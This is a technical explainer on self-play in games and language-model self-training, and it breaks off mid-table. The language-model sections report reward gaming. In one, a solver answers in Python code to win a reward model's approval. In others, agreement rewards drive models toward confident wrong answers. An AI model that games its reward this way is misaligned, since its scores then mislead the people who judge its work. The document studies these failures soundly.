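No single training step measures exploitability. The mixture (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) scores zero against its own copy, as every policy does. Its best reply is to play paper every time, which wins 0.3 per round on average. A training step that moved from the mixture to pure paper would therefore produce a policy that beats the previous one, but exploitability would rise from 0.3 to 1, because scissors always beats paper. Estimating exploitability in a large game requires training a new opponent, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo.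 The result is only a lower bound, since a better opponent might win more.

Low exploitability is also not the only reasonable goal. Choosing each move a third of the time only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Balduzzi and colleagues give the more extreme example of a complicated game with an added option that always forces a tie. A policy that always takes this option has zero exploitability but requires no understanding of the game. They prefer to train a population that covers the game's strategies and can exploit weak opponents. Exploitability is a fixed objective, but someone still has to decide whether it is the right one.

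### When pieces are hidden

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players see where the enemy pieces are but not what they are. When two pieces meet, the players reveal both and usually remove the weaker one from the board.

A much smaller bluffing game shows how hidden information changes the meaning of a position's value. Red has one piece, which is strong or weak with equal probability, and Blue cannot see which. A strong piece always advances. A weak piece advances with probability b, and otherwise the game ends in a tie. If the piece advances, Blue can retreat and lose 0.5, or attack. Attacking wins 1 against a weak piece and loses 1 against a strong one, so its average result is

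(b − 1) / (1 + b).

| How often weak pieces advance | Chance that an advancing piece is weak | Value of attacking | Value of retreating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | −1 | −0.5 |
| One time in three | 25% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Always | 50% | 0 | −0.5 |

The rules and what Blue sees are the same in every row, but the value of attacking changes because it depends on what Red would have done with a weak piece, even when Red's piece is strong. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general feature of such games. A decision's value depends on how the players continue, and also on how they acted and would have acted earlier, because that affects what the hidden pieces are likely to be.

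Backward induction on what Blue sees therefore doesn't work. In the stone game, three stones are worth −1 however the players got there, but here Blue's best decision depends on b, and Red's best b depends on Blue's decision. If weak pieces never advance, Blue should always retreat. But then weak pieces should always advance, so Blue should always attack, and then weak pieces should never advance, which starts the cycle again.

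The equilibrium is mixed, with weak pieces advancing a third of the time and Blue attacking a third of the time. The game as a whole has an exact value, since Red wins an average of 1/3 per game. Blue's decision is worth −0.5 at this equilibrium, but that number depends on both players' policies, so what Blue sees has no exact value by itself, unlike a chess position.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build armies in real time and see only part of the map. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's top league, Grandmaster, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues warn that plain self-play "may chase cycles". They instead trained AlphaStar in a league of learning programs and frozen earlier versions.

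The league's main agents played 35% of their games as ordinary self-play. Most of the others were against past players, chosen with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)^p,

where x is the learner's win rate against that player and p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose p is 2 and the learner beats three old opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. It then plays about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games against them. A plain average would let a learner ignore a rare strategy that always beats it, because losing to one opponent in a hundred still leaves an average win rate of up to 99%. The weighting makes that one opponent matter, which brings the training objective closer to low exploitability.

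The league also contained exploiters, which trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The researchers regularly reset the exploiters that targeted main agents so they could look for new weaknesses. These exploiters gave a rough test of how exploitable the main agents were, and they did worse as training went on, which suggests that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit.

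After 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Nine of the twelve learners were exploiters, which explains only part of this 15,000-fold difference. StarCraft therefore has many cycles, but newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

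In a smaller experiment, plain self-play produced a high Elo rating but forgot more, as measured by its lowest win rate against its own past versions, which a single rating would not show. The league was only one reason for AlphaStar's success. Its networks first learned to imitate human games, and in later training they received extra rewards for following human strategies. Vinyals and colleagues also note that the online matches, in which opponents did not know whom they were playing, do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be in repeated play.

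### DeepNash: changing the reward to reach a fixed solution

An average of past policies is awkward to use with neural networks. The programmer must store many networks or train another one to imitate their average, which introduces errors. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to make the latest network itself approach an equilibrium. They could not minimise exploitability directly, because that would require estimating a best response during training, which is infeasible in Stratego. Their program, DeepNash, repeats three steps:

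1. Choose a reference policy for each player, and change the reward so that a player pays a penalty for choosing a move more often than its reference does.
2. Train in this altered game until the policies stop changing.
3. Make the resulting policies the new references.

When a player chooses move a and the opponent chooses move b, the altered reward is

r − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(π′(b) / π′_ref(b)),

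where r is the reward under the rules, π and π′ are the two players' policies, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The last term pays the player whatever penalty the opponent incurs, so the altered game is still zero-sum.

*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) gives the theory behind this method. It shows that a standard family of learning rules can keep returning close to where it started, and that altering the rewards makes it converge to an equilibrium slightly different from the original game's. Moving the reference then removes that difference step by step.

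Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they don't. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. The example sets η to 0.2 and starts with references that show heads 99.9% of the time. The second row below is the published solution of the first altered game. The later rows come from solving the game again with each new reference.

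| | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| First reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Solution 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| Solution 2 | 47% | 39% |
| Solution 3 | 48% | 50% |
| Solution 4 | 50% | 50% |

At the first solution, if both coins show tails, player 1 wins 1 under the rules but receives 1.39 in training. Training subtracts 0.93 because player 1 shows tails 10.4% of the time instead of its reference policy's 0.1%, and adds 1.32 because player 2 shows tails 73.7% of the time. By the fourth solution, the policies almost match their references, so both logarithms are close to zero and the training reward is close to 1. DeepNash's designers deliberately and repeatedly changed the reward to reach a solution determined by the original game's rules.

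The guarantee applies when each altered game is solved exactly, but DeepNash approximated the solutions with a neural network and a limited number of training steps. The network gave every move a small probability, so an opponent who kept making harmless waiting moves would eventually benefit from a blunder by DeepNash. In a final stage of training, the researchers removed very unlikely moves from the policy.

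DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in 2022 and ranked third there. Sokota and colleagues argue that this record overstates its strength, because most strong players had left the site by then and its opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

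### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues then built a stronger Stratego program, Ataraxos. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. It trained on 163 million self-play games, compared with about 5.5 billion for DeepNash, and the training cost less than $8,000.

For choosing moves, Ataraxos also trains with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, but this reference never changes. It picks a movable piece at random, then one of that piece's legal moves at random. The penalty is strong early in training, when the program makes large updates, and fades as the updates become smaller. As it does, the altered game gradually turns back into Stratego. Fading the penalty too slowly held back the program's play, while fading it too quickly brought fast early gains but then made the program's choices too predictable, which often made it easy to exploit.

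Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before each move. A separate belief network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out its candidate moves on boards sampled from those predictions. Self-play provides correct answers for training this network because the true identity of every piece is known. But it learns probabilities for opponents who arrange and move their pieces as Ataraxos does, and a human may do either differently.

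The search has a similar weakness because it plays out both sides with Ataraxos's own move network, so a penalty keeps its choice close to the network's original policy. The program's Elo rating was 2,095 without search, and search raised it to 2,218 with the penalty but lowered it to 1,733 without the penalty. Sokota and colleagues explain that the unrestrained search exploited quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share. They also caution that Elo is a flawed measure in Stratego, partly because good play involves so much randomness that differences in skill can look smaller than they are.

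The match against Niemeijer was a fairly demanding test of exploitability. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could have kept exploiting any weakness he found. The games were spread over three weeks, and he earned an extra $100 for each win. Still, one person had only 20 games to find a weakness. As with KataGo, beating top humans does not show that Ataraxos is close to an equilibrium.

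### When a moving reference helps

*GARIP* (Savcı, June 2026) compared several kinds of reference in small self-play experiments. One version used a snapshot replaced at regular intervals, as in DeepNash. Another used a running average of the learner's own past networks and also used an averaged opponent. The others had a fixed reference or none. To estimate exploitability, Savcı froze each trained policy, trained a new opponent against it, and recorded how often the new opponent won, so a lower win rate is better.

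| Game | Running average | Snapshot | Fixed reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 43% | 44% | 76% | 79% |
| Othello | 55% | 67% | 92% | 94% |
| Animal Shogi | 43% | 52% | 87% | 25% |
| Hex, 11 × 11 | 92% | 89% | 96% | 93% |

Moving references helped greatly in Connect Four, Othello and the Coin Game, a small test environment that Savcı ran as a contest between two players. In Animal Shogi, a simplified form of shogi on a three-by-four board, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit and won most of its games against the policies trained with moving references. In Hex, every method remained easy to exploit, even after ten times as much training as in the other board games. The fixed reference did poorly throughout, but its penalty never faded, so this result is not evidence against the method used in Ataraxos.

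Savcı concludes that a moving reference helps only where plain self-play cycles and the learner can learn the game. In Animal Shogi, the new opponent's win rate against plain self-play fell steadily during training, from 52% to 28%, whereas in Connect Four it fell only from 90% to 82%. This fits the explanation, but slow learning could also produce the nearly flat curve in Connect Four. Checking whether later versions start losing to earlier ones would be a more direct test. All four board games have perfect information, so perfect play doesn't require randomizing between moves, and any cycles must come from the imperfect policies met in training.

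A moving reference can also do harm if it moves too rarely, because it pulls the learner back towards a policy it has already improved on. In the Coin Game, the new opponent could beat the final policy in none of the runs that replaced the snapshot every 100 updates, 25% of those that replaced it every 200, and 55% of those that replaced it every 800.

Hidden information does not always require a league or a moving reference. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for a real-time strategy game with hidden information using plain self-play and a reward only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the network's parameters still consistently played better than the latest network. Averaging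 parameters needs only one extra network, unlike averaging past play, but it lacks the guarantee that fictitious play has in two-player zero-sum games. For example, averaging the parameters of a network that always plays rock and one that always plays paper may not produce a network that plays each half the time.

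## Hanabi and Diplomacy: when a good move depends on the other players' habits

In a two-player zero-sum game, it makes little difference which equilibrium a program learns. Bard, Foerster and colleagues note in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) that such equilibria are interchangeable, so neither player loses anything if each follows its part of a different one. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) tested this in small games with many equilibria. The choice of reference policy, the device DeepNash uses, determined which equilibrium self-play reached, but results against an optimal opponent stayed the same to within 0.0001.

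Equilibria are no longer interchangeable when players share a goal or need allies. Two players can each play their part in a perfect equilibrium and still fail completely if they are following different equilibria.

### A matching game with two conventions

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a very small example. Two players each send a symbol, 0 or 1. Both score 1 if the symbols match and 0 if they don't. If the players send 0 with probabilities p and q, their average score is

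J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This score gives self-play something fixed to maximise, whereas a zero-sum program's score against its own copy is always zero. But it has two maxima, "always 0" and "always 1". A small increase in p changes J by 2q − 1 times that increase, so each player should move towards whatever its partner already does more often. Training takes the players to "always 0" if both start at 0.51 and to "always 1" if both start at 0.49.

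Suppose run A ends at "always 0" and run B at "always 1". Players from the same run get full marks together, but a player from A paired with a player from B always scores 0. Garrido-Merchán writes that "nothing in the objective records which" convention a run has reached. If half of all runs end at each convention, players from randomly paired runs average 0.5, no better than tossing coins. Longer training would not help, because each run has already found an optimal solution.

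### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5. The team tries to stack each colour in order and scores a point for each card stacked, up to 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of the team's eight information tokens on a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. Three wrong plays end the game, with a score of zero under the published rules.

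Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it wants to play. Players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. If a teammate points out a single red card in a player's hand, the player may conclude that the card is playable, since the teammate would otherwise have little reason to mention it.

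Self-play does not favour conventions that a new partner could work out. Hu, Lerer and colleagues found a Hanabi agent that hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card" (*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2020).

They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network's design. They compared how agents scored with their own training partners and how they scored when paired with separately trained agents, which is called cross-play.

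| Training method | Score with training partner | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play, card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra training task in which the network predicts whether a card is playable, safe to discard or unknown. The four methods are equally good if judged only by the first column.

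### How Other-Play changes the objective

Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies. Other-Play maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, φ swaps the colours. During training, each agent sees the cards under its own random relabelling, so one player's blue may be the other's green. A code such as "blue means discard your first card" then fails in most games, and the agents learn not to use it.

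Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they score only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play produces a policy that pulls one of the nine and scores 1 with its own partner. Other-Play randomizes the partner's choice among those nine, so that policy averages only 1/9, or about 0.11. The tenth lever is still worth 0.9 because no relabelling can swap it with another, so Other-Play chooses it.

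This works only if the game has such an option. In the matching game, swapping 0 and 1 leaves the game unchanged, so every policy has an Other-Play score of exactly 0.5 and training cannot improve it.

Some arbitrary codes also survive relabelling. One Hanabi agent trained with Other-Play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a code that treats all colours alike. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) suggests that the gap of about eight points in the basic version may be a fundamental problem with the method, not a failure of optimisation. Other-Play requires someone to list the game's symmetries beforehand, although *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) shows how to learn them from play.

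Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, where a team that ran out of lives kept the points it had scored. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a good cross-play score did not ensure a good score with people.

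### Newer results with unfamiliar partners

A simpler change nearly closes the cross-play gap in Hanabi. Many learning programs, including QZero, receive a small bonus for keeping their moves random. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) raised this bonus and then had the trained agents always choose their most probable move. In four-player Hanabi, agents with a low bonus scored 24.59 with their training partners and 0.31 in cross-play. With a higher bonus, they scored 24.34 and 24.10. Forkel and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, one that treats symmetrical options alike. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the runs agreed only when the bonus was so large that the agents learned almost nothing useful.

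Agents that agree with one another may still not agree with people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides Hanabi test partners trained on more than 100,000 human games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) used these bots and another that follows written conventions popular with human players.

| Training method, two-player Hanabi | Training partner | Cross-play | Human-trained bots | Convention bot |
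|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, low bonus | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play, high bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Self-play guided by a written program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The high bonus made agents from separate runs almost perfectly compatible with each other but did not improve their scores with the human-trained bots. Off-belief learning, an older method, makes agents interpret a partner's past moves as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them.

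For the last method, the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that follows the human conventions, based on a description of them. A neural network then trained by self-play, with an extra loss term that penalized departures from the program's moves. A high score with the convention bot is expected, since that bot follows the same conventions. The score with the human-trained bots is better evidence, because those bots learned from a large collection of games, not from the written description.

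Players who know human language may still choose different conventions. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had language models play a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro decided that "on" meant cat, while GPT-5.2 considered it natural that "on" meant dog. They lost 10 points, although letting Bob see the animal would have guaranteed a total of 5.

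### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. All players write their orders secretly and reveal them together. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including a rival's. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must form alliances through their moves alone. If the game ends in a draw, each player's share of the score is the square of its centre count divided by the sum of all players' squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66%, 23% and 11%.

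In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without human games. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium for each turn, using its own value estimates for the positions that could follow. The value of that equilibrium becomes the training target, so DORA learns by bootstrapping.

DORA's first test was a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Over 26 games against top human players, it averaged 78% after a correction for random variation. An opponent trained to exploit it won 90.5% of games, so DORA, much like KataGo, was far from an equilibrium even though it was stronger than people.

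Bakhtin and colleagues placed one program among six copies of another, so equally good play would earn an average score of one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| One player | Six copies of | Average score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

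A difference in strength cannot explain the last two rows. If one run had produced a better player, that player should have scored above 14.3% among six weaker ones, but each run scored poorly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs probably reached different equilibria. Allies must agree on details such as which unit attacks and which supports, and a support order has no effect unless it matches the attack exactly. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has shown that DORA reaches an equilibrium in the seven-player game.

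### Keeping a program close to human play

Starting self-play from a network that imitates people helps, but further training gradually moves the program away from human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore put human play into the objective. Their program, Diplodocus, maximises

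u(π) − λ KL(π, τ),

where u is the expected score given the other players' policies, τ is a policy trained to imitate human moves, and KL measures how far the program's policy π is from τ. If the expected scores Q(a) of the moves stay fixed, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but A has an expected score of 0.20 and B has 0.25. The program plays B 15% of the time when λ is 0.1 and 94% of the time when λ is 0.01. The reference τ stays fixed throughout training, unlike DeepNash's, so the penalty has a lasting effect on the solution, as intended.

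During training, Diplodocus models the players with a range of values of λ, so some stay close to human habits and others mainly pursue points. When it chooses its own move in a real game, it uses a low value. The aim is to respond well to human-like players while making fewer mistakes than they do.

Bakhtin and colleagues then held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one program and six humans in each game. Among the 43 participants that played at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA ranked 32nd, with 13%. The margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, but its lead over DORA is fairly clear.

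### Putting the partners into the objective

The rules scored all these games correctly, including the mixed pair's 0 in the matching game and the 1 that each run earns when paired with itself. But the rules do not determine which equilibrium a program should learn, and this affects what a position's value means.

In the stone game, four stones are worth +1 against any opponent. The best possible team score in the matching game is also fixed, at 1, but a player alone can guarantee only an average of 0.5, by choosing at random. Once a player has committed to sending 0, its position is worth 1 with a partner from run A and 0 with a partner from run B. A value network trained in run A would return 1, and further self-play in that run would never reveal that this is wrong for other partners.

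One can reply that the objective was merely incomplete. If D describes the intended partners and how often each will appear, the program can maximise

J_D(v) = the average of J(v, w) over partners w drawn from D.

When the partners are fixed, the score is a fixed function of the policy v, because the partners become part of the environment, as a frozen opponent does. If 70% of partners send 0 and the rest send 1, "always 0" scores 0.7 and "always 1" scores 0.3, so "always 0" is the better policy.

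The reply is correct, and some of the best results depend on this idea. Diplodocus trains for opponents who play somewhat like people. Chirra and colleagues gave language models the same cooperative cooking game with two instructions. More capable models produced policies with a larger gap between their score with their own partner and their cross-play score when told to maximise the former, while more capable models achieved higher cross-play scores when told to maximise the score with independently produced partners.

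However, the rules do not specify D. Someone has to choose it and estimate it, usually from records of past games. Real partners can also adapt during a game or change their habits over the years. Backgammon experts gave up slotting soon after 1990, for example, so a program trained to suit the experts of that year would have become outdated.

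## Language models that write and answer their own problems

People had to choose which partners the Hanabi and Diplomacy programs would train to play with. In some recent methods, a language model (a neural network that produces text) helps determine what it trains on by writing its own problems.

In the more usual method, people collect problems with known answers. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program compares them with the known answer, and training makes the successful ones more probable. If D is the collection of problems and R(a, x) is the score of answer a to problem x, the model maximises

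J(π) = the average of R(a, x) over problems x from D and answers a from policy π.

As long as D and R stay the same, this objective is a fixed function of the policy, like the payoff against a frozen opponent. *LongZero* (2026) describes two later lines of work. The first doesn't use known answers, and the second uses neither known answers nor human-written problems. In the second, D changes whenever the model changes, and in some systems R changes too.

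The basic loop has five steps:

1. The model receives instructions to act as a proposer and writes a problem.
2. A filter discards problems that fail certain checks.
3. The model receives the problem as a solver and writes several answers.
4. A scoring method rates the answers. The solver's reward depends on its score, and the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeded.
5. Training updates the model on both roles.

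Systems differ most in step 4. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank scoring methods from formal verifiers, which guarantee that an accepted answer is right, down to a model's assessment of itself. They observe that systems using higher-ranked methods tend to have demonstrated more improvement.

### When Python computes the answer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built their problems from short programs in the language Python. Each problem involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces. If the program doubles a number and adds 3, for example, the input 4 gives the output 11. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

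- Given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
- Given the program and the output, it finds an input. Any input that produces the right output counts.
- Given several inputs with their outputs and a short description, it writes the program, which Python then tests on examples the solver has not seen.

The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to produce the output. The learner can therefore choose the question, but it can't make a wrong output count as right.

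The solver's basic reward is 1 for a right answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. If r is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's basic reward is

1 − r, or 0 if r is 0 or 1.

Suppose the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts at a problem, so the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. After more training, the solver succeeds in six of eight attempts, and the proposer receives 0.25. Once the solver always succeeds, the proposer receives 0. The reward for proposing the problem falls as the solver improves, even though the correct output stays the same.

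Before a problem enters training, its program must run without an error, use no software packages from a list of risky ones, and give the same output twice. Two runs don't catch every program with random output. A program that returns heads or tails with equal probability passes half the time, and one that returns an unusual value in 1% of runs passes about 98% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the training problems were about code. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. The "zero" in the paper's title refers only to this stage of training, because the starting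 model had already learned from a great deal of human writing and code.

### When the most common answer counts as correct

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two separate copies of one model, a proposer that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers each question ten times. The solver's most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct, and no outside program checks it.

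If p is the share of answers that match the label, the proposer's reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for writing many similar questions. The reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when all of them do. The system keeps a question for the solver's training only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label. The solver then receives 1 for each new answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

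The proposer's reward favours questions on which a shared mistake can easily outvote the right answer. Suppose the true answer to a question is 12. If six of the ten attempts give 12 and the rest are scattered, the label is right, training makes 12 more probable, and the proposer receives a reward of 0.8. If five attempts make the same mistake and give 21, while four give 12, the label is wrong, training makes 21 more probable, and the proposer receives its full reward of 1. When all ten answers agree, the label is probably more reliable, but the solver has little to learn from it.

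The labels did get worse. VentureBeat reports that 79% of them were truly correct in the first round of training, and that the share then fell as the proposer wrote harder questions. Yet the model's scores went on rising for a while. The project page for *R-Zero* gives these results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters:

| Stage | Mathematics average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 27.1 |
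| Trained on an untrained proposer's questions | 44.4 | 30.8 |
| After round 1 | 48.1 | 34.3 |
| After round 2 | 48.4 | 34.9 |
| After round 3 | 49.1 | 34.6 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, when the labels were best. When Huang and colleagues continued training, every model size they tried eventually got worse. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three. Worse labels are an obvious possible cause, but the timing does not prove it. Another is the loss of variety that can occur when a model trains on its own text.

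### Ratings from a reward model and a frozen copy

Many requests to a language model have no single right answer that a program could check or that several attempts could agree on. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) therefore scored answers with a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which replies people prefer. One language model acted as both the proposer, which wrote instructions, and the solver, which followed them. The solver's reward was the reward model's score, and the proposer's was the negative of the solver's average score, so the game was zero-sum.

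In some experiments, play eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when code clearly didn't help. In response, they added a second score, from 0 to 7, which a frozen copy of the starting model gave to each exchange. The proposer and the solver both received this score, so the game was no longer zero-sum and the proposer gained by writing clear requests.

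Neither scorer changes during training, so R is fixed here, much as the rules of a game are. A fixed score can still be wrong, as the replies in Python show. The seven criteria for the second score include whether the request is clear, whether the reply covers its core and whether the user will probably like the style, but not whether the reply is true. After 1,000 updates, the proposer asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one scuba tank. The solver replied that the water pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, but it is about 11 times.

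The training improved the model's replies, as judged by GPT-4o, another language model, which compared them with the starting model's. A copy of the starting model would win a third of these comparisons. The self-play model won 40.6%, close to the 40.9% won by a model trained on Alpaca, an existing collection of instructions. When Kuba and colleagues trained the Alpaca model further with self-play, its win rate rose to 43.1%, but when they left out the second score, it fell to 40.0%. These figures reflect one language model's preferences, and the tests involved a single small model with 3 billion parameters.

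### What happened without a task filter

These systems differ in their models, tasks and filters, so their results do not isolate the effect of the scoring method. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the output of Python programs it had written, and varied three things.

The first was the solver's reward. In some runs an answer earned 1 if it matched Python's output and 0 otherwise. In the others, the solver answered each problem 16 times and an answer's reward was the share of the 16 that agreed with it:

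R(a) = (number of answers equal to a) / 16.

The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate. To measure success, some runs used Python's output as the right answer, and others used the output the proposer had claimed.

Some runs had a filter that admitted a problem only if the program ran and gave the same output twice. The others admitted any problem in a readable format.

Pu and colleagues repeated all seven combinations in a much simpler programming language, described below. The table gives the share of test problems that each model solved.

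| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python's output | Python's output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Python's output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Python's output | Python's output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Proposer's claim | Python's output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Python's output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
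| Proposer's claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

(In the simple language, its own interpreter takes Python's place as the source of correct outputs.)

With the filter, the model learned under every reward, and using agreement as the reward worked almost as well as using the true output. Without the filter, every Python run ended with performance far below the untrained model's.

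Rewarding agreement can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose 10 of the 16 answers are 7, four are 8 and two are 9. Each answer earns the fraction of the 16 that match it, so each 7 earns 0.625, each 8 earns 0.25 and each 9 earns 0.125. The training method compares each reward with the group average, about 0.47, so it makes 7 more probable and the others less, whether or not 7 is correct. Once all 16 answers are the same, each earns the maximum reward of 1. This is also the average, so the reward can no longer correct the solver. A solver that answered 0 to every problem would be in this position, like a checkers polynomial that gives every position the same score and so always matches its own look-ahead.

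Pu and colleagues measured this by subtracting the share of correct answers from the agreement reward. In both Python runs that used agreement without a filter, the difference reached about 1, its largest possible value, within roughly 200 training steps. This means that the solver's answers to the same problem nearly all agreed with each other, but almost all of them were wrong.

The runs that rewarded Python's true output failed for a different reason. Without the filter, the training problems filled up with programs that have no single output. For example, a program may put three words into a set and join them into one line of text, and Python may order the words differently each time. The recorded output is accurate for one run, but it is not the right answer to the question. If all six orders are equally likely, even a perfect solver would match it only one time in six, by chance. The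 proposer would still earn an average of 5/6 for this program, so its reward does not discourage such problems.

The simple language removes this ambiguity. It has 15 operations on whole numbers, such as addition and taking the larger of two values, and every valid expression has exactly one output. Without a filter, the solvers that received the true output stayed near their starting accuracy of 0.53, and only those rewarded for agreement collapsed. Each score comes from 150 test problems, so its standard error is about 0.04. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are therefore clear, but the gains to 0.60–0.63 are less certain.

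Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter is sufficient for stability and that no reward they tested is sufficient without it. The second claim is too strong for the simple language, where a reward based on the true output prevented a collapse without the filter, though it produced little learning. They explain that every program in that language has one output, so the language already guarantees what the filter would check. The claim that the filter is sufficient also needs a qualification, because the filter uses Python. Even in the run that rewarded agreement and trusted the proposer's claims, an outside program checked which problems were valid. R-Zero has no such check.

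It is clearer that the filter protects agreement than why it does. The paper says in one place that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems, but elsewhere that clean problems offer the fastest route to false agreement. It makes the second claim to explain why one unfiltered run collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used Python's output. In the simple language, however, the corresponding run with the true output had a higher final score (0.38) than the one with the proposer's claims (0.18).

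A partly working filter can hide the damage. In further runs that used agreement and the proposer's claims, Pu and colleagues let a chosen fraction of invalid problems through:

| Invalid problems admitted | Accuracy at predicting outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
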